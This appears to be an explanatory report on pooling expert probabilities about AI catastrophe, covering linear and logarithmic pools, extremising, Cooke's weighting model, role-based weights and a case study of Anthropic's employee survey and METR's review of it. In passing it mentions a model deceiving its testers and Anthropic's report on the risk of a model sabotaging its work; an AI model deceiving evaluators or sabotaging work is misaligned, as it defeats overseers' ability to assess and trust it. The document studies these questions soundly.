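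When organisers ask experts for the components of an effect, the pooled result can depend on whether they average or multiply first. Suppose a halt would help only if AI is very dangerous. One expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it is, and expects the halt to cut the risk by 5 percentage points in that case. Another thinks there is a 10% chance and expects a cut of 40 points. Both therefore expect an overall cut of 4 points. But if the organisers average the components first, they get 45% and 22.5 points, which multiply to a cut of about 10 points. It is safer to calculate each expert's overall estimate and then pool the estimates. There is a case for pooling the components first when experts know much more about them than about what follows from them, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, develop a method that starts from such "basic" events.

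### When the rule reverses the verdict

The same two experts, who put the risk at 40% and 1%, now consider a slowdown. The first thinks it would lower the risk and the second thinks it would raise it.

| | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 3% | +2 points |
| Linear pool | 20.5% | 16.5% | −4 points |
| Logarithmic pool | 7.6% | 10.3% | +2.7 points |

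An organiser who did the arithmetic correctly would report that the slowdown lowers the risk by a fifth if they used the linear pool, but raises it by more than a third if they used the logarithmic pool.

With a linear pool, pooling the experts' effects gives the same result as pooling their probabilities first and then taking the difference. Here the pooled effect is the average of −10 and +2 percentage points, so Expert 1 decides the sign by expecting the larger change in percentage points. The logarithmic pool depends instead on proportional changes in the odds. The slowdown multiplies the odds by 0.64 for Expert 1 and by 3.06 for Expert 2. The square root of the product is 1.4, so the pooled odds rise by 40%. Expert 2 decides the sign because tripling a small risk is a bigger proportional change than cutting a large one by a quarter.

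Changing the weights would not easily remove the conflict. The two rules give opposite results about whether the slowdown helps whenever Expert 1 has between a sixth and about 72% of the weight. In that range, the linear pool falls and the logarithmic pool rises. Both rise if Expert 1 has less weight than that, and both fall if Expert 1 has more.

### The difference between medians

Medians have a further problem. Three experts consider another action:

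| | Without the action | With the action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 22% | +2 points |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 5% | −25 points |
| Median of the column | 20% | 12% | +2 points |

The median risk falls from 20% to 12%, although two of the three experts expect the action to raise the risk by 2 points. The median without the action is Expert 2's answer and the median with it is Expert 1's, so the 8-point drop reflects the difference between the two experts as well as the effect of the action.

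The linear pool falls by 7 points, from 20% to 13%, and the logarithmic pool falls from 18.6% to 11.2%. The median of the individual effects is +2 points, which describes the typical expert better but doesn't reflect the size of Expert 3's expected benefit. If Expert 3 has a one-in-three chance of being right, a benefit of 25 points may well matter more than a likely harm of 2. So a report could accurately state both that most experts think the action is harmful and that the average expected effect is beneficial.

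The 8-point gap between the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's medians for slow and rapid progress may also differ from the change that a typical expert expected. The same is true of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the study of biological safeguards.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. A common way to do it is to raise the pooled odds to some power k greater than 1:

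extremised odds = (pooled odds)^k

Pooled probabilities are extremised because experts may have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, then find independent evidence that takes each of them to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so someone with both pieces should divide them by nine, which gives 10%. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 25%. Extremising the logarithmic pool with k = 2 squares its odds, from 1:3 to 1:9, which gives the correct 10%.

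Making the pooled probability more extreme than the experts' average would be wrong if they had seen the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. An expert who sees it land heads once should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If a second expert saw the same flip, two thirds is still right. If the second saw a different flip, also heads, the right answer is three quarters.

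Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, work out how much evidence the logarithmic pool can waste. Suppose you and a colleague start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. You see 70 heads in 100 flips, and your colleague sees 30 heads in another 100. If you pool your probabilities for each possible bias, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips, when it should reflect 100 heads in 200. The pool shifts beliefs in the right direction but leaves them less confident than they should be.

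Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues extremised real forecasts with good results, using a logarithmic pool whose weights added up to 2 instead of 1. This is the same as setting k to 2 if the forecasters' starting point was 50%.

Strictly, though, we should push the pool away from the probability the experts held before they saw their separate evidence, which may be far from 50%. Suppose two experts now put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. Pushing this away from 50% with k = 2 gives 1.2%. But if both started at 1% and moved to 10% on independent evidence, the right answer is 55%. Experts have no agreed starting probability for AI catastrophe, so organisers could not say with confidence whether to push the number up or down.

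Experts on AI risk have also read many of the same papers and arguments, which weakens the case for extremising. (A later section discusses how independent their opinions are.) If organisers do extremise, they should use the same k and starting point for both probabilities, so that the sign of the effect stays the same. Its size can still change a lot. In the slowdown example, the logarithmic pool rises from 7.6% to 10.3%, but after extremising away from 50% with k set to 2, it rises from 0.7% to 1.3%.

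### Arguments for each rule

The linear pool is exactly right if one expert has the correct model of the problem, the others add nothing, and we have no idea which expert is correct. It also suits decisions where the value of an action is proportional to the change in probability. A funder who thinks Experts 1 and 2 are equally likely to be right about the slowdown should expect it to cut the risk by 4 points. Because probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, one careless answer cannot move a large panel's average very far.

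A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to averaging probabilities, using a lottery as an example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent bet. Another commenter replies with an example that uses the same numbers, in which ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their answers on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. In this case the outlier is the one to trust, but we couldn't know that from the numbers alone.

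The logarithmic pool makes most sense when experts are well calibrated, because a calibrated expert gives a very low probability only on strong evidence. Neyman's example is a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither finds it. Each expert gives the bed they checked a very low probability and divides the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool then gives the third bed about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. Neyman also reports that the logarithmic pool typically does better than the linear pool on real-world data.

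That evidence comes from questions whose answers people could check. Nobody has shown that experts who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% are better informed than those who put it at 1%, yet the lower estimates can greatly reduce the logarithmic pool. The linear pool therefore seems a better default for estimating how an action changes the risk, although it can give too much influence to an unfounded high estimate.

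The median is a good summary of a panel's middle view because a few absurd answers hardly affect it. For the effect of an action, though, the median of the experts' individual estimates of the change in risk is more informative than the difference between the panel's median risk with the action and its median risk without it.

The choice of pooling rule can also depend on what the pooled number is for. Dietrich and List distinguish fairly representing a group's opinions from best estimating the truth. They think linear pooling can be justified for the first purpose but not the second. To estimate the truth, they prefer the logarithmic pool if the experts share their information. If each has private information, they favour multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, which has a similar result to extremising. Their objection to linear pooling as an estimate seems too strong for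 cases where one expert's model is right and we can't tell whose, but their distinction is useful because a poll meant to tell the public what experts think need not use the same rule as a funder deciding what to support.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that the linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random when forecasts are scored with the Brier score. The logarithmic pool does the same for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

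We can check this with the answers of 40% and 1%. If catastrophe happens, the experts' Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.98, an average of 0.670, while the linear pool of 20.5% scores 0.632. If it doesn't happen, the experts average 0.080 and the pool scores 0.042. The pool is better by 0.038 in both cases. Any other probability would score worse than 20.5% in one of the two cases.

The two scores differ most over small probabilities. Under the Brier score, answers of 1% and 0.1% score almost the same. Under the logarithmic score, an answer of 0.1% scores much worse than 1% if the event happens. Someone who cares a great deal about telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. A funder comparing the benefits of two actions might instead care about percentage points, which would be a reason to prefer the linear pool.

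### What a poll should publish

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) conclude in their survey, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, that no pooling rule is "universally accepted or uniformly best". Organisers should therefore publish enough data for readers to try other rules, most usefully a table with one anonymous row per expert showing that expert's probabilities with and without the action.

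Publishing the two sets of answers separately is not enough, because readers can't see how each expert's answer changed. In the example with three experts, the answers were 10%, 20% and 30% without the action and 12%, 22% and 5% with it. Suppose instead that the first expert went from 10% to 5%, the second from 20% to 12% and the third from 30% to 22%. Charts of the two sets of answers would look the same, but all three experts would now think the action lowers the risk, instead of only one.

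The table should also include each expert's weight, and the organisers should explain how they treated answers of 0% and 100%. If they asked about several kinds of catastrophe, readers need the answers for each kind, since adding them up before or after pooling can give different results. Some experts' answers may not add up to 100%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that a linear pool of such answers will usually not add up to 100% either, whereas the logarithmic pool hides the problem by rescaling. It therefore helps to publish the experts' original answers.

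In a small panel, even anonymous rows of answers might reveal who gave them. The organisers can then publish rounded probabilities, or do the calculations themselves and report the effect under the linear and logarithmic pools, the median of the individual effects, and how many experts expected the risk to rise, fall or stay the same. They should name their main pooling rule before they see the answers, so that they can't choose the one that gives the effect the sign they prefer.

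## Deciding how much weight each expert gets

The linear and logarithmic pools both need a weight for each expert. Organisers can weight everyone equally, favour people whose past forecasts were accurate, or favour people whose jobs seem to give them relevant knowledge. Equal weights give more influence to whichever group has more people on the panel.

### How much better weights can help

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces equal weighting to Francis Galton, who found in 1907 that the average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. Statisticians have since devised many advanced methods, including weighting experts by past performance, but these have usually improved forecasts only slightly.

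A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased and make independent errors, with typical errors (standard deviations) of 2 and 3 points. The plain average of their forecasts has a typical error of 1.80 points. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors, which gives the first forecaster 69% and the second 31%. These weights reduce the error to 1.66 points, so knowing exactly how good each forecaster is improves the result by only 8%. If the organisers misjudge who is better and give the weaker forecaster 69%, the error rises to 2.17 points, 20% worse than the plain average.

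Weights help more when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. If two forecasters have typical errors of 2 and 10 points, the best weights cut the error of their average from 5.1 points, with equal weights, to just under 2. Weighting by accuracy is therefore most valuable when organisers can reliably identify people who are much less accurate than the rest.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Researchers have used it to estimate volcanic hazards and how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the steps.

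The organisers begin by asking seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* weights eight experts on the American steel industry, and one of its seed questions is what share of US pig iron is used in Indiana. An expert usually answers each question with three numbers. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.

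These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, that means one true value in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. The model measures the mismatch between these expected shares and the actual ones:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

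Here N is the number of seed questions, s₁ is the share of true values that fell in the first interval, and p₁ is the share that should have. A perfect match gives T = 0. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ones. The organisers choose a range for each question that is slightly wider than the span of the experts' answers and the true value. They then compare the expert's answer with a distribution spread evenly over that range:

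information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

In this formula, r₁ is the fraction of the range that the first interval covers. The information score is the average of the formula's value over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Suppose the range for every question is 0 to 100, and Expert A always answers with the three numbers 20, 50 and 80, while Expert B always answers with 40, 50 and 60.

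| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

Both experts are overconfident. Only two of the 20 true values should have fallen outside each expert's 90% intervals, but four fell outside Expert A's and eight fell outside Expert B's. Expert B's information score is five times Expert A's, but Expert A's calibration score is a hundred times Expert B's, so Expert A gets nearly all the weight.

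The last step is to choose a cut-off, a calibration score below which experts get no weight. To choose it, the organisers try different values, pool the remaining experts' answers each time, and score the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest score. With a cut-off of 0.05, Expert B would drop out and Expert A would have all the weight.

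The organisers then use these weights in a linear pool for the questions they want answered. Those could include the probability of an AI catastrophe with and without a slowdown, as long as people who are good at estimating steel production or benchmark scores are also good at estimating such probabilities.

Overconfidence like Expert B's is common in forecasts about AI. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% intervals on questions such as how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest. On that question, the intervals were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the true value.

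### Whether it beats equal weights

The evidence is mixed on whether the classical model improves on equal weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) summarises two earlier comparisons. One, from 2008, found that the classical model gave narrower but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights. The other, from 2009, found that the two methods performed about equally well and that both beat relying on the single best expert.

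Williams and colleagues compared three methods while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease: the classical model, equal weights, and a structured discussion called the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. In the structured discussion, experts first give private estimates, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and the discussion did best. This was only one exercise, but it shows that discussion, like calculated weights, can give better-informed people more influence.

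In October 2026, Calleo tested the classical model on simulated panels, each with eight experts and 20 seed questions. Some experts were well informed, some were calibrated but knew little, and others were biased or overconfident. Calleo then compared the pools on new questions of the same type. Without a cut-off, the classical weights reduced the error by 16–19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, almost all the weight fell on one or two experts, and the error ranged from about 6% lower than with equal weights to 1% higher.

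The cut-off did so little good partly because averaging works by letting different people's errors cancel out, and little cancels with only one or two people. Organisers also choose the cut-off using the seed questions, so it can suit those questions without suiting new ones. The better result without a cut-off is evidence for accuracy weights, but the simulation favoured them because its experts differed a lot in quality, and those who did well on the seed questions had the same advantages on the new ones.

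Weights can be just as lopsided on real panels. Calleo reanalysed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001. The optimised weights still gave 98.2% of the total weight to the least badly calibrated expert. Across 45 published studies, three quarters of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

Part of the difficulty is that panels ask few seed questions. The median in those 45 studies was ten. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any busy AI researcher will make.

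Asking more questions also helps less if their answers depend on the same thing. In the political violence study, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge in attacks would have raised all eight answers together, so failing to predict it would have counted against an expert eight times. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

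Good experts can score badly when the seed questions are strongly related. In Calleo's simulations of this case, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo's correction made the scores fairer but did not improve the pooled forecasts, partly because it also gave some weight back to badly calibrated experts.

### Accuracy weights and AI forecasts

The answers to seed questions about AI share a common cause, the general pace of AI progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much this can matter. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It asked 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive the century. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known.

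The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, so pooling the forecasts helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

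Participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the least accurate quarter. So giving accurate participants more weight would have left the average estimate of long-run risk about the same.

Accuracy may still be a useful basis for weights despite this result, which rests on only 38 questions. Many of them were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters. Forecasters' scores therefore depended partly on whether they expected little change, a habit that could be a serious weakness in someone forecasting the effects of advanced AI.

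The two groups were not equally accurate about AI progress. The tournament had four questions about AI's performance on tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

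| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. We can illustrate how this could affect weights by treating each group as a single forecaster, starting them at 50% each, and multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome of each question. After all four questions, the experts would have about 98% of the weight.

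That is far too much, because the four outcomes are not independent. Someone who failed to foresee how fast language models would improve would probably have been wrong about all of them. If we count the four as one surprise and use the typical ratio of 2.8 to 1 between the two groups' probabilities, the experts get 74% of the weight.

Climate questions would have shifted weight the other way, toward superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters were also closer on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, though both groups' forecasts were more than thirty times too high.

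An organiser could therefore favour experts by using the AI questions, favour superforecasters by using the climate questions, or treat them almost equally by using all 38. For a poll on AI risk, the AI questions seem the most relevant. But they test whether someone can predict how fast AI will improve, which is different from knowing whether slowing it down would make people safer. (A later section covers why seed questions about that are so hard to find.)

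More recent results also favour people close to the technology. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts of 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

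Todd's comparison is informal and doesn't score each group on the same questions. It also covers a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would look good, whether or not they understood the reasons for it. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output so far. So the people who best predict AI capabilities could differ from those who best predict AI's economic effects.

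Some questions can't show which group forecasts better because all the groups give similar answers. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), computer scientists, economists, industry staff, think-tank researchers, superforecasters and the public all gave broadly similar forecasts. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, according to Todd, though formal validation could take several years. Nearly everyone had thought this unlikely so soon, which is a reason to trust all the groups less on AI progress but not to shift weight between them.

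LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because its questions cover dates from the end of 2025 to decades away. Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether people who make accurate short-run forecasts have different views about the long run. If the most accurate members agree about the effects of AI, that would be some reason to give them more weight.

### The argument for weighting by role

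When organisers cannot measure experts' accuracy, they may weight them by job instead. A role weight depends on the group an expert belongs to, such as company safety staff, and not on the expert's own record. The argument for giving a group extra weight has four premises.

First, the role must give people evidence that others lack. Company safety staff can test models before release and see accidents that their employers never announce. Think-tank staff may hear from officials how a government would probably react to a proposal. Independent researchers seldom have such private information, but they spend more time on questions such as whether a slowdown would help. The case for giving them weight therefore depends more on the quality of their reasoning than on access.

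An expert's evidence must also be relevant to the question. Whether a one-year slowdown would lower the risk depends on how dangerous the next models would be, how much safety work people would do in the extra year, and whether rivals such as China would catch up. A researcher who has watched a new model deceive its testers has evidence about how dangerous the next models would be, and perhaps about how much safety work people would do, but that evidence doesn't help predict what China would do. A role weight that is sensible for one part of the problem may therefore be wrong for the whole.

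One solution is to ask about each part separately and give each group more weight on the parts it knows best. This uses people's knowledge more precisely, but the organisers would have to pool the estimates for each part before combining the parts. As the previous section showed, that can give a very different answer from pooling everyone's overall estimates.

The third premise is that the extra evidence from a role improves estimates more than any bias from that role harms them. Suppose insiders' estimates of an effect have a typical random error of 2 points, and their role also shifts all their answers 3 points in the same direction, while outsiders have a typical random error of 3 points and no bias. One insider's typical error is then √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points, so a single outsider is more accurate despite knowing less.

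Asking more people makes the difference larger. If the random errors are independent, the average of 20 outsiders has a typical error of 0.7 points, while the average of 20 insiders is still off by about 3, because they all share the bias. Organisers could subtract the bias if they knew its size, but usually they can only guess at its direction. (The next section looks at the evidence of bias in each group.)

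Finally, the people who answer must represent their group. Staff at leading AI companies made up 18% of the people on LEAP's original lists but only 8% of those who responded to the first survey. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights so that this group counted for 16%, roughly doubling each member's influence. The adjustment works if company staff who answer surveys think like those who don't. If the people with the most alarming information have employers who discourage them from talking, giving more weight to their colleagues will not recover what they know.

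If the first two premises fail, a group has no claim to extra weight. If the third fails, extra weight makes the pooled estimate worse, and if the fourth fails, the extra weight goes to the wrong people. All four may hold when, for example, company safety staff estimate the chance that a current model would deceive its testers. They are much harder to establish for estimates of the effect of a slowdown.

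Reputation is another possible substitute for accuracy, but its record is poor. Some researchers have weighted experts by how often others cite them, or asked the experts which of their colleagues deserve the most weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes critics' complaints that these methods give inaccurate results and often exclude people who have worked mainly in industry. Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which the classical model did better than weights based on citations. In AI, weighting by citations would favour academics over company staff who cannot publish their work, and over independent researchers who publish mostly on blogs.

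### Pooling within groups, then across them

A two-stage pool makes role weights explicit. The organisers first combine the answers within each group, for example by taking the mean, and then take a weighted average of the group results:

pooled effect = v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + … + vₖmₖ

Here m₁ is the mean effect the first group expects, and v₁ is that group's weight. The group weights add up to 1. If the first group has n₁ members, each has a weight of v₁/n₁ in the final result, so the two-stage pool is the same as a linear pool with unequal individual weights. The same is true of the logarithmic pool but not of the median, because the median of the group medians can differ from the median of everyone's estimates.

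If every person counts equally, each group's weight is its share of the panel, whether or not anyone intended that. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's second survey were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A simple average would therefore have given the think-tank staff 35% of the weight and industry 21%.

Instead of using these weights, Murphy and colleagues give each of the four categories in LEAP 25% by default, and also adjust for age, experience, continent and other characteristics. Before those adjustments, one industry expert in the second survey counts as much as 1.7 think-tank researchers.

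Giving each group equal weight is no more neutral than giving each person equal weight. LEAP's original lists, before the organisers added more people to get enough responses, had 1,773 names, of which 367 (21%) were from policy and 561 (32%) from industry. So the think-tank staff could reasonably get 35%, 25% or 21% of the weight, depending on whether the organisers base the weights on who answered, give each category the same weight, or use the original lists.

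The result also depends on how the organisers define the groups. If they split industry into safety staff and other staff and weighted all groups equally, industry would have two fifths of the weight instead of a quarter. Independent researchers have no category of their own in LEAP, so they can count only as members of another group. Murphy and colleagues classify people by their current job, so a professor who joins an AI company moves from computer science to industry even if their views stay the same.

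These choices make little difference to most of LEAP's published forecasts. In the first three surveys, differences between the four categories were small and rarely statistically significant. But those surveys mostly asked what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Groups that agree on those questions could still disagree about whether a particular policy would lower the risk.

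### Checking whether the weights matter

Suppose 70 people estimate how a slowdown would change the risk of catastrophe. On average, the 20 company staff estimate a change of −2 percentage points, the 40 think-tank staff −0.5 points, and the 10 independent researchers +3 points. The independent researchers think the slowdown would let a more careless developer take the lead.

| Basis for the weights | Company staff | Think-tank staff | Independents | Pooled effect |
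|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person equal | 29% | 57% | 14% | −0.43 points |
| Each group equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | +0.17 points |
| Company staff favoured | 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.38 points |
| Independents favoured | 25% | 25% | 50% | +0.88 points |

The same answers can therefore make the slowdown look helpful or harmful. An organiser could honestly write that the panel expects a slowdown to lower the risk or to raise it, depending on whether they reported only the first row or only the second.

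A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes as the weights change. The most useful number is often the weight at which the sign reverses. If the other two groups share the remaining weight equally, the pooled effect is an increase in risk whenever the independents have more than 29%. On these estimates, the slowdown would help if the independents deserve about a tenth of the weight, but do harm if they deserve half.

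The weight the independents need to make the pooled effect positive depends on how the rest is divided. They need 14% if the rest all goes to think-tank staff, who expect only a small benefit, and 40% if it all goes to company staff. Below 14%, the pooled effect is always negative, and above 40% it is always positive. In between, readers also have to decide how much to trust company staff relative to think-tank staff.

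Organisers can also agree on a range of weights for each group before they see the answers. If every group must get between 20% and 50% of the weight, the pooled effect in this example could range from −0.55 to +0.95 points. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting +0.17 alone.

A sensitivity analysis sometimes shows that the choice of weights doesn't change the sign of the pooled estimate. If the independents had expected −0.2 points instead of +3, all three groups would have expected a benefit on average, and no group weights could have made the linear pool positive. The organisers could then have reported the sign with some confidence and varied the weights only to show how uncertain the size is.

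The analysis should cover individuals as well as groups, especially when a small group has a large weight. Suppose nine of the ten independents expect an effect of +1 point and the tenth expects +21. Their average is +3, as before, but would be +1 without the tenth person. With equal group weights, removing that one person out of 70 would change the pooled effect from +0.17 to −0.5 points, reversing its sign.

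A different pooling rule, such as the weighted median, is also worth trying with the same weights. If everyone gives their group's average answer, the weighted median is −0.5 points whether each person or each group gets equal weight.

No good evidence supports any particular set of role weights on a question like this one. Tests of experts' accuracy cover different questions, and the premises behind role weights are mostly guesses. Organisers therefore do better to publish each group's result, the pooled results under several sets of weights, and the weights at which the pooled result switches between an increase and a decrease in risk. Decision-makers can then choose the weights and defend them openly.

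## What each group of experts knows and how its position biases it

Giving a group extra weight makes sense only if its members' knowledge improves their estimates more than their position distorts them. Organisers rarely know how large the distortion is. They usually have only a suspected motive, a reason someone might lean one way, such as owning shares in an AI company. A measured bias is a consistent error that someone has found, either by comparing answers with what happened or by showing that something irrelevant, such as a question's wording, changes the answers. A gap between two groups' answers is weaker evidence than a measured bias, because it shows that at least one group is wrong on average but not which one.

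### Company staff

Employees of AI companies have early access to new models and private test results. They also know how well safety procedures work day to day, which is hard to learn from a published policy.

Many AI company employees also own shares or share options in their employer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. But it isn't obvious how owning shares would bias someone's view of a slowdown. A slowdown could delay revenue, which gives shareholders a motive to doubt that it would make anyone safer. It could also protect a leading company from smaller rivals, which gives that company's shareholders a motive to believe that it would. Safety staff may also be motivated to believe the danger is real, because their work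 matters more if it is. Nobody seems to have measured how much these motives change employees' estimates.

Much more is known about one occasion when a company relied on its employees' judgement, because outsiders later examined how it collected their answers.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's safety policy sets levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. In early 2026, one of these levels was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. A model with this ability might speed up AI research so much that safety measures could no longer keep pace.

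Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models fell short. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of these tests that they could no longer show that it fell short. In one test, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold with an experimental set-up, and Anthropic had treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the company's document on its abilities and risks, that its decision now rested "primarily on an internal survey" of staff.

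Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 members of the company's technical staff. Anthropic chose some from general research channels and others from infrastructure and maintenance roles, to make the group more representative. The company asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None believed that the model met this threshold. They said it could not manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

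In the system card, Anthropic described the case for ruling out the ability as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and predicted that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. As a precaution, the company also published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

### METR's review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, began reviewing this part of the risk report in March 2026. Anthropic gave it unpublished documents, including the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults in the survey.

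The most serious problem was the choice of answers. On the main question, the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees had privately put it at 30%, Anthropic would have got the result it reported, even though a linear pool of their real opinions would have been 30%, which is far too high to rule the ability out.

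The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They saw the safety level at stake in the survey's title, and read in its first line that their answers were a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem, but thought it could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

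Anthropic also followed up with the five of the 16 employees who had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The reviewers worried that people feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The reviewers saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

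One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a second conversation, and one did not say. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Following up with only one side can bias the results even if every conversation is fair. Suppose two of the five had mistakenly pictured too easy a threshold, and two of the other eleven had pictured one that was too hard. Talking to all 16 would correct all four mistakes, but talking only to the five would correct just the two that made the model look capable and leave the two that made it look weak.

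METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well, because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' work. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. That mistake makes AI look more useful than it is, whereas the wording and the follow-ups would make it look less capable. So we can't tell from the review whether the employees' answers were wrong overall or, if they were, in which direction.

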